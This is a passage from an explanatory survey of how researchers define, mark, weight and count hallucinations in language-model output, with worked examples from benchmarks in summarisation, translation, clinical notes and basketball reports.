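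In an example from Liu and colleagues, a user asks for the capital of Freedonia, described as a country above New York. According to a retrieved document, Freedonia is a fictional country from a Marx Brothers film and has no real capital. The model's output gives the capital as Freedstadt and the population as two million. The conflict policy ranks the document above the question, so the claim about the capital is false. Liu and colleagues mark the population as unknown because no document gives one, so it doesn't count as a hallucination, although FAVA's annotators would surely have marked it.

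The definition is meant to include the earlier ones as special cases, but this treatment of unknown claims makes that difficult. Maynez and colleagues counted every unsupported addition as a hallucination, and many of these would now be unknown. A rule that whatever the reference leaves out is false would make them hallucinations again. Liu and colleagues use such a rule for a program that operates a web page. The page's code lists every button, so a "Submit" button missing from the code doesn't exist. The rule doesn't suit the forecast, because a table without wind speeds doesn't imply that the air is still.

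The definition also doesn't settle which reference world to use. With it, the two researchers who differ over Sherlock Holmes can describe their disagreement precisely, since one uses the passage and the other uses the real world, but they can't resolve it. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this limit and add that the conflict policy may be subjective when sources disagree. They aim only to make researchers state these choices.

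The choice of reference is easy only where the researchers have built the world themselves. *HalluWorld* (2026), a companion benchmark, does this with grid worlds, chess and computer terminals. Among the dozen models tested, the leading ones made few errors about what they had directly observed, but they still made errors in remembering and in predicting the results of an action. These tests avoid disputes about what is true, but they offer little help in choosing a reference for a news summary.

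*LAAF* (2026), a framework for accountability in applications built on language models, gives another recent definition, which lists the options without choosing between them. It calls fluent output a hallucination if it is not supported by the input, the retrieved context "or the world". If Monday turns out windy, this definition doesn't settle whether the strong winds are a hallucination, because they are supported by the world but not by the table.

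### Wrong answers with stated uncertainty

All the standards so far compare what a text states with some reference. Kim and colleagues also consider how the text states it. They require an error to be confident, because a confident error gives the reader no cue to check it.

*LAAF* rejects confidence as the defining property, because a model may hedge a supported claim and assert an unsupported one. Liu and colleagues treat "X is likely true" as a claim about probability and exclude it unless it is specific enough to be false, as in "X is 70% likely". Even a specific probability is hard to mark as wrong in a single text. If a forecast gives a 70% chance of rain on Monday and Monday stays dry, the forecast may still have been right, and only a long run of such forecasts could show otherwise.

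Kim and colleagues also divide confident errors into two types by rewording the question. If the model answers some version correctly, they call the error a semantic illusion, after an experiment in which people say that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the ark, although they know it was Noah. If no version gets a correct answer and the model never expresses doubt, they call the error a confabulation.

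They tried this on two small open models, using general-knowledge questions without a source. At first, 36% of the questions the models got wrong counted as confabulations and 2% as expressed uncertainty. The researchers then added an instruction to the set of test conditions, inviting the model to say it didn't know. Confabulations fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%.

The models' answers to the original questions need not have changed, because the label depends on every version of the question. If a model confidently gives a wrong answer to the original question and expresses doubt only under another wording, the error counts as expressed uncertainty, even though a user who asked only the original question would have seen no doubt. A model that first says it doesn't know, then answers a reworded question correctly, gets the label "semantic illusion", which counts as hallucination.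 These labels may be useful for finding out what a model knows, but they are a poor guide to what a particular reader was told. An annotator marking a single response could instead record whether each statement is false and, separately, whether the text expressed doubt about it.

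## Judging errors by their effect on the reader

The source standard and the world standard each determine whether a statement is an error, but not how much the error matters. Suppose a doctor prescribes 10 mg of a drug and two programs summarise the consultation. The first makes two harmless inferences, such as that a patient who "drove here from the office" has a job. The second makes one error, giving the dose as 100 mg. A developer who only counts errors would choose the second program, although the wrong dose could poison the patient.

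Counting errors can also miss a sentence that is supported by its source but still misleads readers. If the source says a hotel's bar offers "pool and darts", a summary that lists "pool" among the hotel's attractions is supported, but readers may think the hotel has a swimming pool.

Both cases suggest judging an error by what a reader is likely to believe or do because of it. In practice, this means giving annotators more labels than "right" and "wrong", or weighting some errors more than others.

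### Additions a reader might welcome

Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) took the first approach in *FaithBench*. They collected summaries of the same 75 passages from each of ten models, 750 in all, and favoured passages whose summaries automatic detectors had disagreed about. Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked and labelled every suspect span.

A benign span is clearly a hallucination by the source standard, but general knowledge, common sense or logic supports it, so a reader would accept or even welcome it. In an example from Bao and colleagues, the passage mentions "President Biden" and the summary calls him Joe Biden. An unwanted span is a clear hallucination without such support. For example, a summary says that someone threw away a pizza, but in the passage they ate it. The remaining label, questionable, covers spans that some people would call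 hallucinations and others wouldn't. For example, a train is 2 hours and 45 minutes late in the passage and "almost 3 hours" late in the summary.

Bao and colleagues added this middle ground because users often value what a model contributes from its own knowledge, and because even their annotators disagreed about some spans. Agreement was lower with the two middle labels included, and they took this as a reason for having those labels.

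The line between benign and unwanted inferences is still hard to draw. One passage names *Finding Dory* and its directors without stating that it is a film, and "film" counts as a benign inference. Another reports 77,984 confirmed cases in China and elsewhere by 22 February 2020, and "the disease" counts as unwanted because the passage doesn't establish that these are cases of a disease. Most readers would probably infer a disease more quickly than they would infer that *Finding Dory* is a film.

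The labels also don't rank errors by harm. When Bao and colleagues give a whole summary the label of its worst span, they treat "questionable" as worse than "benign". By that ranking, "almost 3 hours" (questionable) is a worse error than "Overeating causes obesity" (benign), a claim that one summary in their examples draws from a remark about a large lunch. An unsupported compliment to a pizza and a wrong company name are both labelled "unwanted".

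Still, the choice of labels to count affects how models compare. The table gives the response error rates and ranks of four of the ten models. All four are now several generations old, and the rates are high because the passages were deliberately difficult.

| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | Any of the three labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 40% (1st) | 53% (1st) | 67% (2nd) |
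| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44% (2nd) | 53% (1st) | 61% (1st) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48% (3rd) | 61% (4th) | 83% (7th) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 56% (6th) | 64% (5th) | 69% (4th) |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet falls from third place to seventh when benign additions count, because in 21% of its summaries the worst fault was a benign one. But each model wrote only 75 summaries, so the gap between Claude and Gemini in the first column is six summaries.

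### Exaggeration in hotel descriptions

Advertising is harder to judge because some exaggeration is expected. In *HotelCheckSpan*, Schmidtova, Dusek and Mahamood (2026) built a dataset of hotel summaries, each based on one or more descriptions of the hotel. Annotators marked faulty words as incorrect, misleading or not checkable, and several language models marked the same kinds of error for comparison. The researchers say the difference between a factual error and an exaggerated interpretation is often subtle, for people as well as programs. They also found that agreement about a whole summary could hide disagreement about which words were wrong and how to label them.

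The same team had used these labels in an earlier study, *Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025). It defines content as incorrect if it contradicts the description or contains a severe error, such as an airport in the wrong country. Content is not checkable if the description doesn't mention it, for example a claim that the hotel accepts pets. Content is misleading if it appears in the description but the summary changes its apparent meaning. Examples include the confusion over "pool" and the question of whether an attraction 10 km away is "close". In another example, the summary advertises a "rooftop terrace and garden", but the hotel stands on the roof of an airport car park surrounded by greenery.

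The annotation instructions allowed some exaggeration. A summary could call a hotel "a local gem" without support in the description, but the instructions gave quietness as an example of a subjective claim that is not checkable. This makes some sense, since a guest might well choose a hotel because it is quiet and is less likely to choose one because it is a gem. But many phrases fall between the two, and annotators had to decide for themselves which ones mattered.

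In the 2025 study, 124 crowd workers checked 496 summaries, with two workers per summary. They found no errors in 58% of the summaries. They marked not-checkable content in 20%, misleading content in 19% and incorrect content in 7%, and some summaries had more than one kind. The researchers then assessed the business impact of 60 marked spans with help from staff at trivago, the hotel search company where the study took place. They found no actual error in 32 of them, so the crowd workers' figures are probably too high. They judged that 13 of the other 28 were unlikely to cause complaints, 13 might cause some, and 2 were likely to lead to demands for compensation or a serious risk to the company's reputation.

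Incorrect statements most often had the larger effects, followed by not-checkable ones. The scale measures harm to the company, so it can understate how much misleading statements affect readers. For example, if a guest booked a room because the text described attractions as "close", found that they were far away and never complained, the error would count as low impact.

### Weighted errors in translation

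Translation researchers have worked out explicit weights for errors. In Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), an annotator marks each error and gives it a severity and a category, such as accuracy, fluency or style. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) adapted the framework for professional translators, who judged news translated from English into German and from Chinese into English.

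In their version, a major error is a real mistake in translation or grammar and adds 5 penalty points. A minor error is a smaller imperfection and adds 1 point, or 0.1 if it only concerns punctuation. Leaving out a comma still adds 5 points if it changes the meaning, as it would in "Let's eat, grandma". Annotators use neutral marks for personal preferences, which add no points. A passage too garbled for annotators to identify individual errors gets 25 points, the worst possible score.

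A program translates the German forecast "Am Montag regnet es bei 12 Grad" (Monday will be rainy at 12 degrees) as "On Monday it will be dry , with temperatures amounting to 12 degrees." An annotator might mark the translation as follows.

| Marked text | Problem | Severity | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "dry" | Accuracy: the source forecasts rain | Major | 5 |
| "amounting to" | Style: awkward | Minor | 1 |
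| Space before the comma | Punctuation | Minor | 0.1 |
| "On Monday it will be" | The annotator prefers "Monday will be" | Neutral | 0 |

The score is 5 + 1 + 0.1 + 0 = 6.1. "Dry" is one of three errors but accounts for 82% of the total.

Freitag and colleagues fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for major errors. They chose 5 because it gave the best balance between ranking the systems stably and telling them apart. This statistical reason doesn't show that readers mind a major error five times as much as a minor one. With these weights, five awkward phrases count as much as telling someone that a rainy day will be dry. *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used a scheme from the translation company Unbabel that adds a critical level worth 10 points and gives every minor error 1 point. If the annotator judged "dry" to be critical,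 the sentence would score 12.

Freitag and colleagues' method changed the results considerably. The German test compared ten translations, three of them by humans. One of the three came last in the official ratings from a 2020 competition, but all three took the top places under MQM. The weights don't fully explain the change, because professional translators who gave each passage a score from 0 to 6 also put the human translations first.

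MQM is slow and requires trained specialists. *Error Span Annotation* (Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues, 2024) drops MQM's error categories and keeps only major and minor severity. Annotators mark the errors, using a "missing" tag for omissions, and then score the whole passage from 0 to 100. In the tutorial, a German sentence means "The dog ran outside." The translation "The dog walked outside" has a minor error and should score about 80, while "The dog stayed inside" has a major error and should score about 20.

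Kocmi and colleagues rank systems by this overall score because summed penalties grow with the length of a passage and can count one mistake twice. A passage with two major errors loses 10 points, and a passage twice as long with the same density of errors loses 20. In one of their examples, a program translated "I've entered the burrata dimension" with the German verb for entering data, which also made the auxiliary verb wrong. The annotator marked both words but still gave the translation 70 out of 100.

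The trial covered 12 translation systems and one human translation, all from English into German. Kocmi and colleagues compared the results with an earlier, high-quality set of MQM annotations. Their method ranked 94.9% of system pairs in the same order as those annotations, as did a new round of MQM. The typical annotator took 34 seconds per passage with their method and 49 with MQM.

They also calculated which weights best reproduced the annotators' overall scores, and found that a major error counted 4.8 times as much as a minor one. This is close to Freitag and colleagues' ratio of 5, which suggests that the ratio reflects how people judge translations. But the tutorial had taught the annotators to deduct about 20 points for a minor error and 80 for a major one, so they may have learned part of the ratio there.

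### Hallucinations and omissions in medical notes

In medicine, severity can refer to a more definite consequence. Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025), in *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, had GPT-4 write notes from 25 transcripts of mock consultations with a family doctor. They used 18 set-ups, mostly variations in the instructions, which produced 450 notes. Fifty doctors shared the checking, with two doctors checking each note sentence against the transcript for hallucinations and each transcript sentence against the note for clinically relevant omissions. A senior clinician settled disagreements.

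The doctors called an error major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment when left uncorrected, and minor otherwise.

| | Sentences checked | Errors | Major errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hallucinations | 12,999 in the notes | 191 (1.47%) | 84 (44% of errors) |
| Omissions | 49,590 in the transcripts | 1,712 (3.45%) | 286 (16.7% of errors) |

Asgari and colleagues emphasise that hallucinations were much more likely than omissions to be major. Major hallucinations were most common in the plan, the part of a note that sets out what patients and colleagues should do next. Some of these reversed what the doctor had said in the consultation. But because omissions were much more frequent overall, there were still over three times as many major omissions as major hallucinations, and a safety check that looked only for hallucinations would have missed most of the major errors.

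The grades also helped in choosing between set-ups. One revised set of instructions reduced both major and minor omissions but slightly increased hallucinations. The change looked worthwhile because most of the hallucinations under the new instructions were minor, although the original instructions would have looked better on a count of hallucinations alone.

Asgari and colleagues also rated the major errors on a five-level scale of possible harm based on the rules for medical devices. The scale combines the severity of an injury with the number of patients affected, so one death is "major" and several deaths are "catastrophic".

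The overall rates are a poor estimate of how a finished product would perform. One set-up, in which the model first extracted a list of facts, produced 54 of the 191 hallucinations. Another started from notes that already contained errors. The study used the same 25 transcripts throughout and only one model, which is now old. Asgari and colleagues carried out the work at Tortus AI, a London company, and took the original instructions from its product. The severity grades are predictions, because no patient was treated on the basis of these notes. Even so, few studies assess possible harm to patients. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a reporting checklist for research on medical summaries, cites a review of 30 studies in which only one had analysed the risks to patient safety.

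### Whether severity brings back opinion

The main objection to all these schemes is that they bring back the subjective judgement that a fixed source was meant to limit. Two annotators can agree from the same table that "dry" is wrong, but to agree on how serious the error is, they also need a similar idea of who will read the forecast and how they will use it. Freitag and colleagues left out the critical level partly because they thought the line between critical and major errors would be highly subjective.

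The distinction between major and minor errors is not very reliable either. When Kocmi and colleagues compared two sets of MQM annotations of the same translations, about 50% of the errors overlapped with an error in the other set, but only 24% overlapped with one of the same severity. When annotators repeated the work two months later, only about 29% of the errors they marked overlapped with their own earlier marks, and 17% also had the same severity.

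A binary label also requires the annotator to judge how much an error matters, but it doesn't record that judgement. An annotator who has to mark "almost 3 hours" as right or wrong must still decide whether a 15-minute difference matters, and nobody who reads the label can tell that it was a close call. Freitag and colleagues similarly think that overall scores always rest on an implicit identification of errors. An unweighted count also involves a judgement of severity, because it gives a wrong dose and a harmless inference the same weight.

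This reply is a good argument for recording severity, but it doesn't make the grades more consistent. Researchers can limit some of the subjectivity by keeping the marks separate from the weights. If they publish the spans with their severities, a hospital can apply a heavier penalty to major errors than a travel site would, without anyone annotating the texts again. Knowing why an annotator chose a grade also helps. *Is GPT-3 Text Indistinguishable from Human Text?* (2021) had annotators explain each error they marked as well as rate its severity, so someone who disagrees with a rating can at least see the reasoning behind it.

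## How a scheme for marking wrong words is designed

An annotation scheme consists of the error categories, rules and procedure that annotators use to decide what to mark. Other people can use a published set of marked spans only if they know the scheme behind it.

Marking words takes longer than scoring a text, but an editor can act on the marks directly, and marks from many texts can be counted by type of error. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, found that the newest of three programs for writing basketball reports made 15 errors per report, compared with about 21 for an older one, but made more than twice as many errors that mislead through context. The programs had described different games, so this isn't a fair ranking, but a single accuracy score would have hidden the newer program's larger number of misleading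 errors.

### What an annotation consists of

Kasner and colleagues define the task formally. An annotator receives a text *Y*, a source *X*, guidelines *G* and a list of categories *C*, and returns a set of annotations. Each annotation has the form

⟨*s*, *e*, *c*, *r*⟩

where *s* and *e* are the positions in the text where the span starts and ends, *c* is a category from the list, and *r* is an optional reason. If positions are counted in characters, including spaces, the annotations for "Monday will be dry at 12 degrees with strong winds" are:

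- ⟨16, 18, contradictory, "the table lists rain"⟩ for "dry"
- ⟨39, 50, not checkable, "the table has no wind data"⟩ for "strong winds"

The guidelines and the category list are part of the input, so the same marks can be right under one scheme and wrong under another. The definition doesn't specify how much of a phrase belongs in a span, or whether two spans may overlap. It also cannot record missing content, because *s* and *e* must be positions in the text.

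### The basketball protocol

Thomson and Reiter designed their protocol to be slow and careful, so that researchers could use its results to test cheaper methods. They tried it on 21 basketball reports, averaging 289 words, from three neural systems.

The annotators checked the reports against real-world facts rather than the data the programs had received. For example, if the data records that the Memphis Grizzlies played at home but doesn't name the city, a program might sensibly guess that the game was in Memphis. Thomson and Reiter wanted to count this as an error only if the team had played somewhere else. This standard was also easier for people who knew basketball, since they could look things up on the websites they normally used.

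The table shows the number of errors in each category. Most of the examples come from an illustrative report that Thomson and Reiter put together about a game between the Grizzlies and the Phoenix Suns.

| Category | Example | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number | The Grizzlies scored "59" in the first half (it was 46) | 184 |
| Name, including days of the week | "Monday" (the game was on a Wednesday) | 105 |
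| Word | The Grizzlies "out-scored" the Suns in the first half (they scored less) | 80 |
| Context | "Isaiah Thomas added 15 points", straight after a sentence about the Grizzlies (he played for the Suns) | 19 |
| Not checkable | "averaging 19 points on the season so far" | 6 |
| Other | Anything else, as a last resort | 3 |
| No majority for any category | | 21 |

The total is 418 errors, or about 20 per report. The context category is unusual because the marked statement can be literally true. Thomas did score 15 points, but the reader will think he scored them for the other team.

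Thomson and Reiter advertised for annotators on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid about $20 an hour. Applicants first had to mark a report that the researchers had already annotated, and find at least 70% of the known errors. Eighteen people took this test. Ten made no effort, four found too few errors, and one passed but took no further work. The remaining three annotated all 21 reports. An earlier trial with five annotators per text had cost more without changing the results much.

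The annotators marked the errors in a Word document and gave each one a category and a correction. Some sentences can be corrected in more than one way. For example, one report states that Lou Williams scored 30 points and had 6 rebounds. Those figures belong to Solomon Hill, and Williams had 14 points and 1 rebound. An annotator could mark both numbers or just the name. The annotators were to choose the version with the fewest errors, so here they would mark just the name.

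The researchers then merged the three sets of marks by hand. They ignored trivial differences in where a mark began or ended, such as "Boston Celtics" and "the Boston Celtics". If one annotator had broken a rule, for instance by labelling a wrong day of the week as a word error, they used the version that followed the rule. Otherwise they took the majority view. Agreement on categories was high, with a kappa of 0.79, but they calculated it after correcting the marks that broke the rules, so the figure partly reflects those corrections.

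Most of the remaining disagreements arose because one annotator hadn't marked an error that the other two had. On inspection, that annotator had usually missed it. Wrong words were harder to annotate consistently than wrong numbers. All three annotators marked and labelled 124 of the 184 number errors the same way, but only 29 of the 80 word errors.

Annotating each report cost about $30 in payments and fees and took half an hour of a researcher's time. Thomson and Reiter could then use the annotations to test an existing automatic measure, which extracts facts from a report and compares them with the game data. Systems had scored above 90% on this measure, but it detected only 34% of the number errors and 39% of the name errors that people had marked, and it could not detect any other kind.

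### What the authors later revised

*Evaluating factual accuracy in complex data-to-text* (Thomson, Reiter and Sundararajan, 2023) describes a larger exercise with 90 reports and a more formal procedure. Annotators could not mark overlapping spans, and they used a priority order to choose a category when several applied. A curator then compiled a master list of the errors that most annotators had found. If one annotator marked a player's name and another marked his two statistics, the curator listed the name because it was the simpler correction, and noted that two people had found the problem but only one had marked it that way.

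The researchers also added a verification round, in which four people rechecked the 796 of the 1,836 listed errors that lacked exact agreement on both the words and the category. All four confirmed 702 of them, and three of the four confirmed another 57. The researchers discounted the other 37. This is good evidence that the listed errors are real, although three of the four checkers were the original annotators, who did not see their earlier answers.

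It is harder to tell how many errors the annotators missed, because the list of verified errors includes only those that at least two of the three annotators had marked in some form. An error that only one of them noticed isn't on the list and can't count as missed. Individually, the annotators found between 82% and 87% of the listed errors, and any two of them together found at least 95%. Thomson and colleagues conclude that a pair is likely to find most of the errors in a text, but the rule for listing errors made a high figure for pairs almost certain.

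The verified list probably missed some errors. One annotator made 2,049 marks, of which about 1,880 were valid. That is more than the 1,799 errors on the list, even though this annotator found only 82% of them. Some of the extra marks will be different ways of marking listed errors, such as marking two numbers instead of a name, but perhaps not all of them.

The rule about choosing the fewest errors was also hard to apply. One report credited 22 points to "Dwyane Dragic" of the Toronto Raptors, a player who doesn't exist. One annotator took him to be Goran Dragić of the Miami Heat and marked seven errors. Another took him to be Lou Williams of the Raptors and marked nine, though correcting those nine would have changed fewer characters. The first annotator was right according to the instructions, but Thomson and colleagues doubt that either reading is correct, since nothing in the program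 determines which player the sentence was meant to be about. They also point out that annotators can't easily search every possible set of corrections for the smallest.

### Where a span begins and ends

Annotators need a rule for how many words to mark, even when they agree on what is wrong. In Mu-SHROOM, a 2025 competition to detect hallucinated spans in 14 languages, annotators had to mark the fewest characters that would need to change to correct the text. Characters are a practical unit because some languages, such as Chinese, don't put spaces between words.

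In *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?*, CH-Wang, Van Durme and colleagues (2023) asked annotators to mark the smallest span that would need to change to make the response grounded, meaning supported by its source. In one example from their guidelines, the source lists a restaurant's prices as less than £20, but the description reads that prices "will never exceed £20". Annotators should mark "will never exceed". In another, a turkey in bowling is described in the source as three strikes in a row, but the response is "four consecutive strikes is known as a turkey, also known as a strike". Annotators should mark "four" and the whole of "also known as a strike".

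Two other possible rules are to mark the whole phrase that contains the error and to mark the whole entity, such as a full name or a quantity with its unit. The table applies all four rules to the Monday forecast. The last column covers the variant where the text gives 21 degrees instead of 12.

| Rule | Rain error | Wind error | Share of words marked | Variant with 21 degrees |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
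| Fewest characters that must change | "dry" | "strong winds" | 30% | "21" |
| Smallest span whose change makes the text grounded | "dry" | "with strong winds" | 40% | "21" |
| Whole phrase | "will be dry" | "with strong winds" | 60% | "at 21 degrees" |
| Whole entity | "dry" | "strong winds" | 30% | "21 degrees" |

Every rule gives two errors, but the word error rate under the third rule is twice the rate under the first. As Thomson and colleagues point out, boundaries don't matter when only counting errors. They do matter when comparing two annotators' marks or checking whether a detector has found the same words as a person.

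The first two rows are less certain than they look, because both rules limit the marking to the minimum without making clear what should be left afterwards. An annotator who imagines replacing "strong winds" with something supported can leave "with" unmarked, but one who imagines deleting the claim has to delete "with" too, or the sentence breaks off. The second row includes "with" because CH-Wang and colleagues marked the whole added clause in the bowling example. The first rule also leads to odd results if taken literally. If the forecast said 19 degrees instead of 12, only the character 9 would have to change.

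The whole-entity rule doesn't apply to "dry", which isn't an entity, so the annotator marks only that word. The rule is more useful in basketball reports, which contain many names and numbers.

Some schemes let the length of a span depend on the category of error. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate across Languages?* (2025) uses the FAVA categories, and its instructions describe entity and relation errors as usually one or two words long, while an invented or unverifiable span can be anything from a word to a whole statement. This is natural for annotators, but it makes the word error rate depend on the kind of error as well as the number of errors. If a model got names wrong instead of inventing the same number of statements, its word error rate would fall even though it made just as many errors.

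Worked examples probably help more than the wording of the rule because they can settle cases like "with", but they don't settle every case. One of CH-Wang and colleagues' annotators marked both words of "high rated" in a description of a restaurant, while another marked only "high". The researchers considered such differences reasonable because the annotators generally agreed on what the response had got wrong.

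### Categories, overlaps and knock-on errors

With a longer list of categories, developers get more detail, but annotators who find the same error have more ways to disagree about its category. Kasner and colleagues used two categories for translation errors, six for texts written from data and 18 for propaganda techniques in news articles. Thomson and Reiter tried linguistic categories such as "incorrect referring expression" but dropped them because some annotators struggled to understand them. They kept an "other" category but told annotators to avoid it, because some annotators in the pilots had used it for errors that belonged in other categories.

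Six simple categories still left some doubtful cases. A "double-double" in basketball means that a player reached double figures in exactly two statistics, so a wrong one could be a number error or a word error. It was also sometimes unclear when to use "not checkable". In the later study, annotators were supposed to look back only five games, so a claim that a team had won four of its last eight should have been uncheckable. But if the team had lost all of its last five, an annotator could work out that the claim was false.

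Sometimes two errors affect the same words. For example, a player's name may be wrong, and the corrected name may still mislead because of the sentence before it. Kasner and colleagues allowed spans to overlap in two of their three tasks, but not in the third, translation. Thomson and colleagues allowed no overlap and ranked name errors above context errors. Some annotators still recorded both errors by giving the player's first name one category and his surname the other.

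An error can also cause further errors. Thomson and Reiter discuss a sentence that puts the Bucks ahead for most of a game and adds that "they led by double-digits", although the leading team was the Lakers. "Bucks" is a name error, but it is unclear whether "they" is a second one. Their 2020 paper leaves this question for a future version of the scheme. Suppose the forecast continued "so you can leave your umbrella at home". Marking this advice as well as "dry" counts one misreading of the table twice. But if the advice is left unmarked, an editor who corrects only the marked words will publish a forecast of rain with advice to leave the umbrella at home. Annotators could mark both and note in the reason field that one error follows from the other, so that editors can correct both and the misreading can still be counted once.

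Schemes also differ in how they count neighbouring errors. If both numbers in a score such as "30-20" are wrong, Thomson and Reiter count two errors. CH-Wang and colleagues tell annotators to merge two marked spans that have no text between them. Error counts from different schemes are therefore hard to compare, even for the same text.

Sometimes a sentence has so much wrong with it that annotators can't pick out individual errors. One basketball report gave the Suns "a commanding Game 1 loss" and a 118-0 record in a playoff series, although the game wasn't a playoff game. Thomson and Reiter considered a "nonsense" category but couldn't define it clearly. Another option is a fixed penalty, which Freitag and colleagues used for garbled translations, but it doesn't record what went wrong.

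### Content that is missing

Huidrom's empty marks and the "missing" tag used in translation let annotators record omissions by adding something to the text or the interface. Thomson and colleagues don't count omissions in their measure of accuracy, because a 300-word report can't include everything in a table of a thousand figures. They treat the choice of what to include as a separate question.

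Kasner and colleagues' "misleading" category, which applies to facts that are technically true but leave out important information, covers part of the gap. If the whole forecast is "Monday will reach 12 degrees", an annotator could mark it as misleading because it leaves out the rain. The category applies only if a statement in the text gives the wrong impression without the missing fact. A forecast that covered only Tuesday would contain nothing to mark, even if the source had a storm warning for Monday.

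### Pilots, training and qualification tests

Researchers find many of these problems by having people try out the guidelines. CH-Wang and colleagues had 17 annotators do 50 practice annotations for each of three tasks, looked for common errors and disagreements, and rewrote the guidelines before the main annotation. The final guidelines cover some very specific cases, such as a news article reporting that forecasters first predicted 13 to 20 named storms and later revised this to 13 to 19. A summary that gives the first figure is wrong unless it makes clear that this was the initial forecast.

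Rewriting the instructions doesn't resolve every disagreement between annotators. Thomson and Reiter's pilot annotators disagreed about whether a basketball team's "frontcourt" has two players or three. The researchers added a glossary but later removed it, because it made the task more complicated and people who thought they already knew the word didn't look it up.

Training is another way to prepare annotators. Mishra and colleagues gave each annotator a one-on-one session with a worked example and time for questions. Such sessions are hard to arrange for an online crowd, so crowdsourced projects tend to rely on qualification tests instead.

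The tests are scored differently. The 70% threshold for the basketball reports counted only the known errors an applicant found, so someone who marked far too much could still pass. Kasner and colleagues used the F1 score, which also penalises unnecessary marks. Applicants had to score above 0.5 against the researchers' own annotations on five examples, and 50 of 230 passed. The researchers' average F1 with one another was only 0.444 on the 12 texts from which they picked those examples, though they may have picked easier ones for the test. Even so, a test like this selects people who annotate as the researchers do. When the researchers often disagree with one another, it may reject some applicants who read carefully but came to a different view.

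The annotation software also makes some difference. Thomson and Reiter's annotators worked in Word, which needed no special website, but nothing in the document stopped them from choosing a category the rules excluded. In the later study, someone had to copy every mark into another program. *factgenie* (Kasner, Plátek and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that lets people mark spans in a web browser, using categories the researchers choose, and displays the results immediately. It also collects annotations from language models in the same format, so researchers can compare them directly with the human ones.

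### Merging the marks

When several people have annotated a text, researchers usually need to combine their annotations into one final version. CH-Wang and colleagues had three people annotate each response and counted a token (a word or part of a word) as hallucinated if at least two of them had marked it. This majority vote is quick, needs no further judgement, and smooths out small differences in where the marked passages begin and end. If one annotator marks "with strong winds" and the other two mark "strong winds", the result is "strong winds".

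A token vote works less well if people correct the same error in different ways. Suppose the weather table lists Tuesday as dry and Monday as rainy, both at 12 degrees. For "Monday will be dry at 12 degrees", one annotator marks "Monday", another marks "dry", and the third misses the error. No token has two votes, so the sentence passes as correct, although two of the three annotators saw the error. Thomson and colleagues' curator would have kept it. But a curator needs time and has to judge what the annotators meant, and this one accidentally left out a few errors.

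Annotators can also settle their differences by discussion. For *HalluVerse25* (2025), a dataset in English, Arabic and Turkish, two native speakers per language labelled the type of hallucination in edited sentences and discussed each disagreement until they settled on one label. With only two annotators, a majority vote could not have settled these disagreements. Discussion is also a good way to catch oversights, which caused most of the disagreements over the basketball reports. Thomson and Reiter would have preferred to use it there but found it difficult to organise with workers on Mechanical Turk. However, readers can't tell from the final label whether an annotator was persuaded or just gave in.

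## Checking statements or rewriting the text instead of marking words

Rules about where a span begins and ends make annotation more consistent, but some researchers think the span is the wrong unit. In their view, an error is a false or unsupported statement, and a statement has no natural start or end in a text.

Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, give the example of a summary of an article about Philips, which had sold over 250,000 units on Amazon. The summary mentions "a record number of sales", but the article doesn't mention a record. An annotator could reasonably mark "a record number of sales", "record number" or just "record". According to the summary, the police ordered Amazon to cease operations, but they had actually allowed Philips to carry on. If an annotator marks "ordered by the police to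 cease operations", a reader might think the order was real but came from someone else.

The same problem affects detectors. In *SHAM-Bench* (2026), the spans marked by a detector built on GPT-5-mini overlapped with 75% of the 10,066 reference spans, which suggests that many of its apparent errors are only disagreements about where a span starts or ends. But when the detector marked too much, its spans averaged 23 words longer than the reference spans, which is easily enough to include a second statement.

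### Splitting a text into claims

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, proposed the best-known alternative. They split a text into atomic facts, which are short sentences that each convey one piece of information, and check each one against a chosen reference. These are claims in the sense used here. The score for a response is

FActScore = claims that the reference supports ÷ all claims in the response

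and a model's score is the average over the prompts it answers. The method assumes that nobody could dispute whether the reference supports a claim, that all claims matter equally, and that the reference doesn't contradict itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against Wikipedia, because these come reasonably close to meeting the assumptions.

For FActScore, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, drafted a list of the claims in each biography, and annotators revised it. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported, not supported or irrelevant. The work cost about $4 per biography. Two people labelled a tenth of the data and agreed on 88% to 96% of the labels, depending on the system. ChatGPT's sentences contained 4.4 claims on average, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported claims, so a single label for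 each sentence would often have hidden which claims were unsupported.

InstructGPT scored 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3%, and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers, 71.5%. These are 2023 systems. The scores count irrelevant claims as failures, which affects PerplexityAI most because it often copied search results that had little to do with the person. Without the irrelevant claims, its score would be about 85% and ChatGPT's about 65%.

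Labeling a claim as wrong doesn't show exactly where the error is in the text. If an annotator rejects the claim "The police ordered Amazon to cease operations", the label doesn't show whether the company, the police or the order is wrong. An editor also has to find the words in the summary that the claim came from, since the claim may not appear there verbatim.

### How the split changes the score

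Claims don't have clear boundaries either. The table shows three ways to split "Monday will be dry at 12 degrees with strong winds" into claims, each checked against the earlier weather table.

| Claims | Supported | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monday will be dry at 12 degrees. Monday will have strong winds. | 0 of 2 | 0% |
| Monday will be dry. Monday will be 12 degrees. Monday will have strong winds. | 1 of 3 | 33% |
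| Monday will be dry. Monday will be 12 degrees. Monday will be windy. Monday will have strong winds. | 1 of 4 | 25% |

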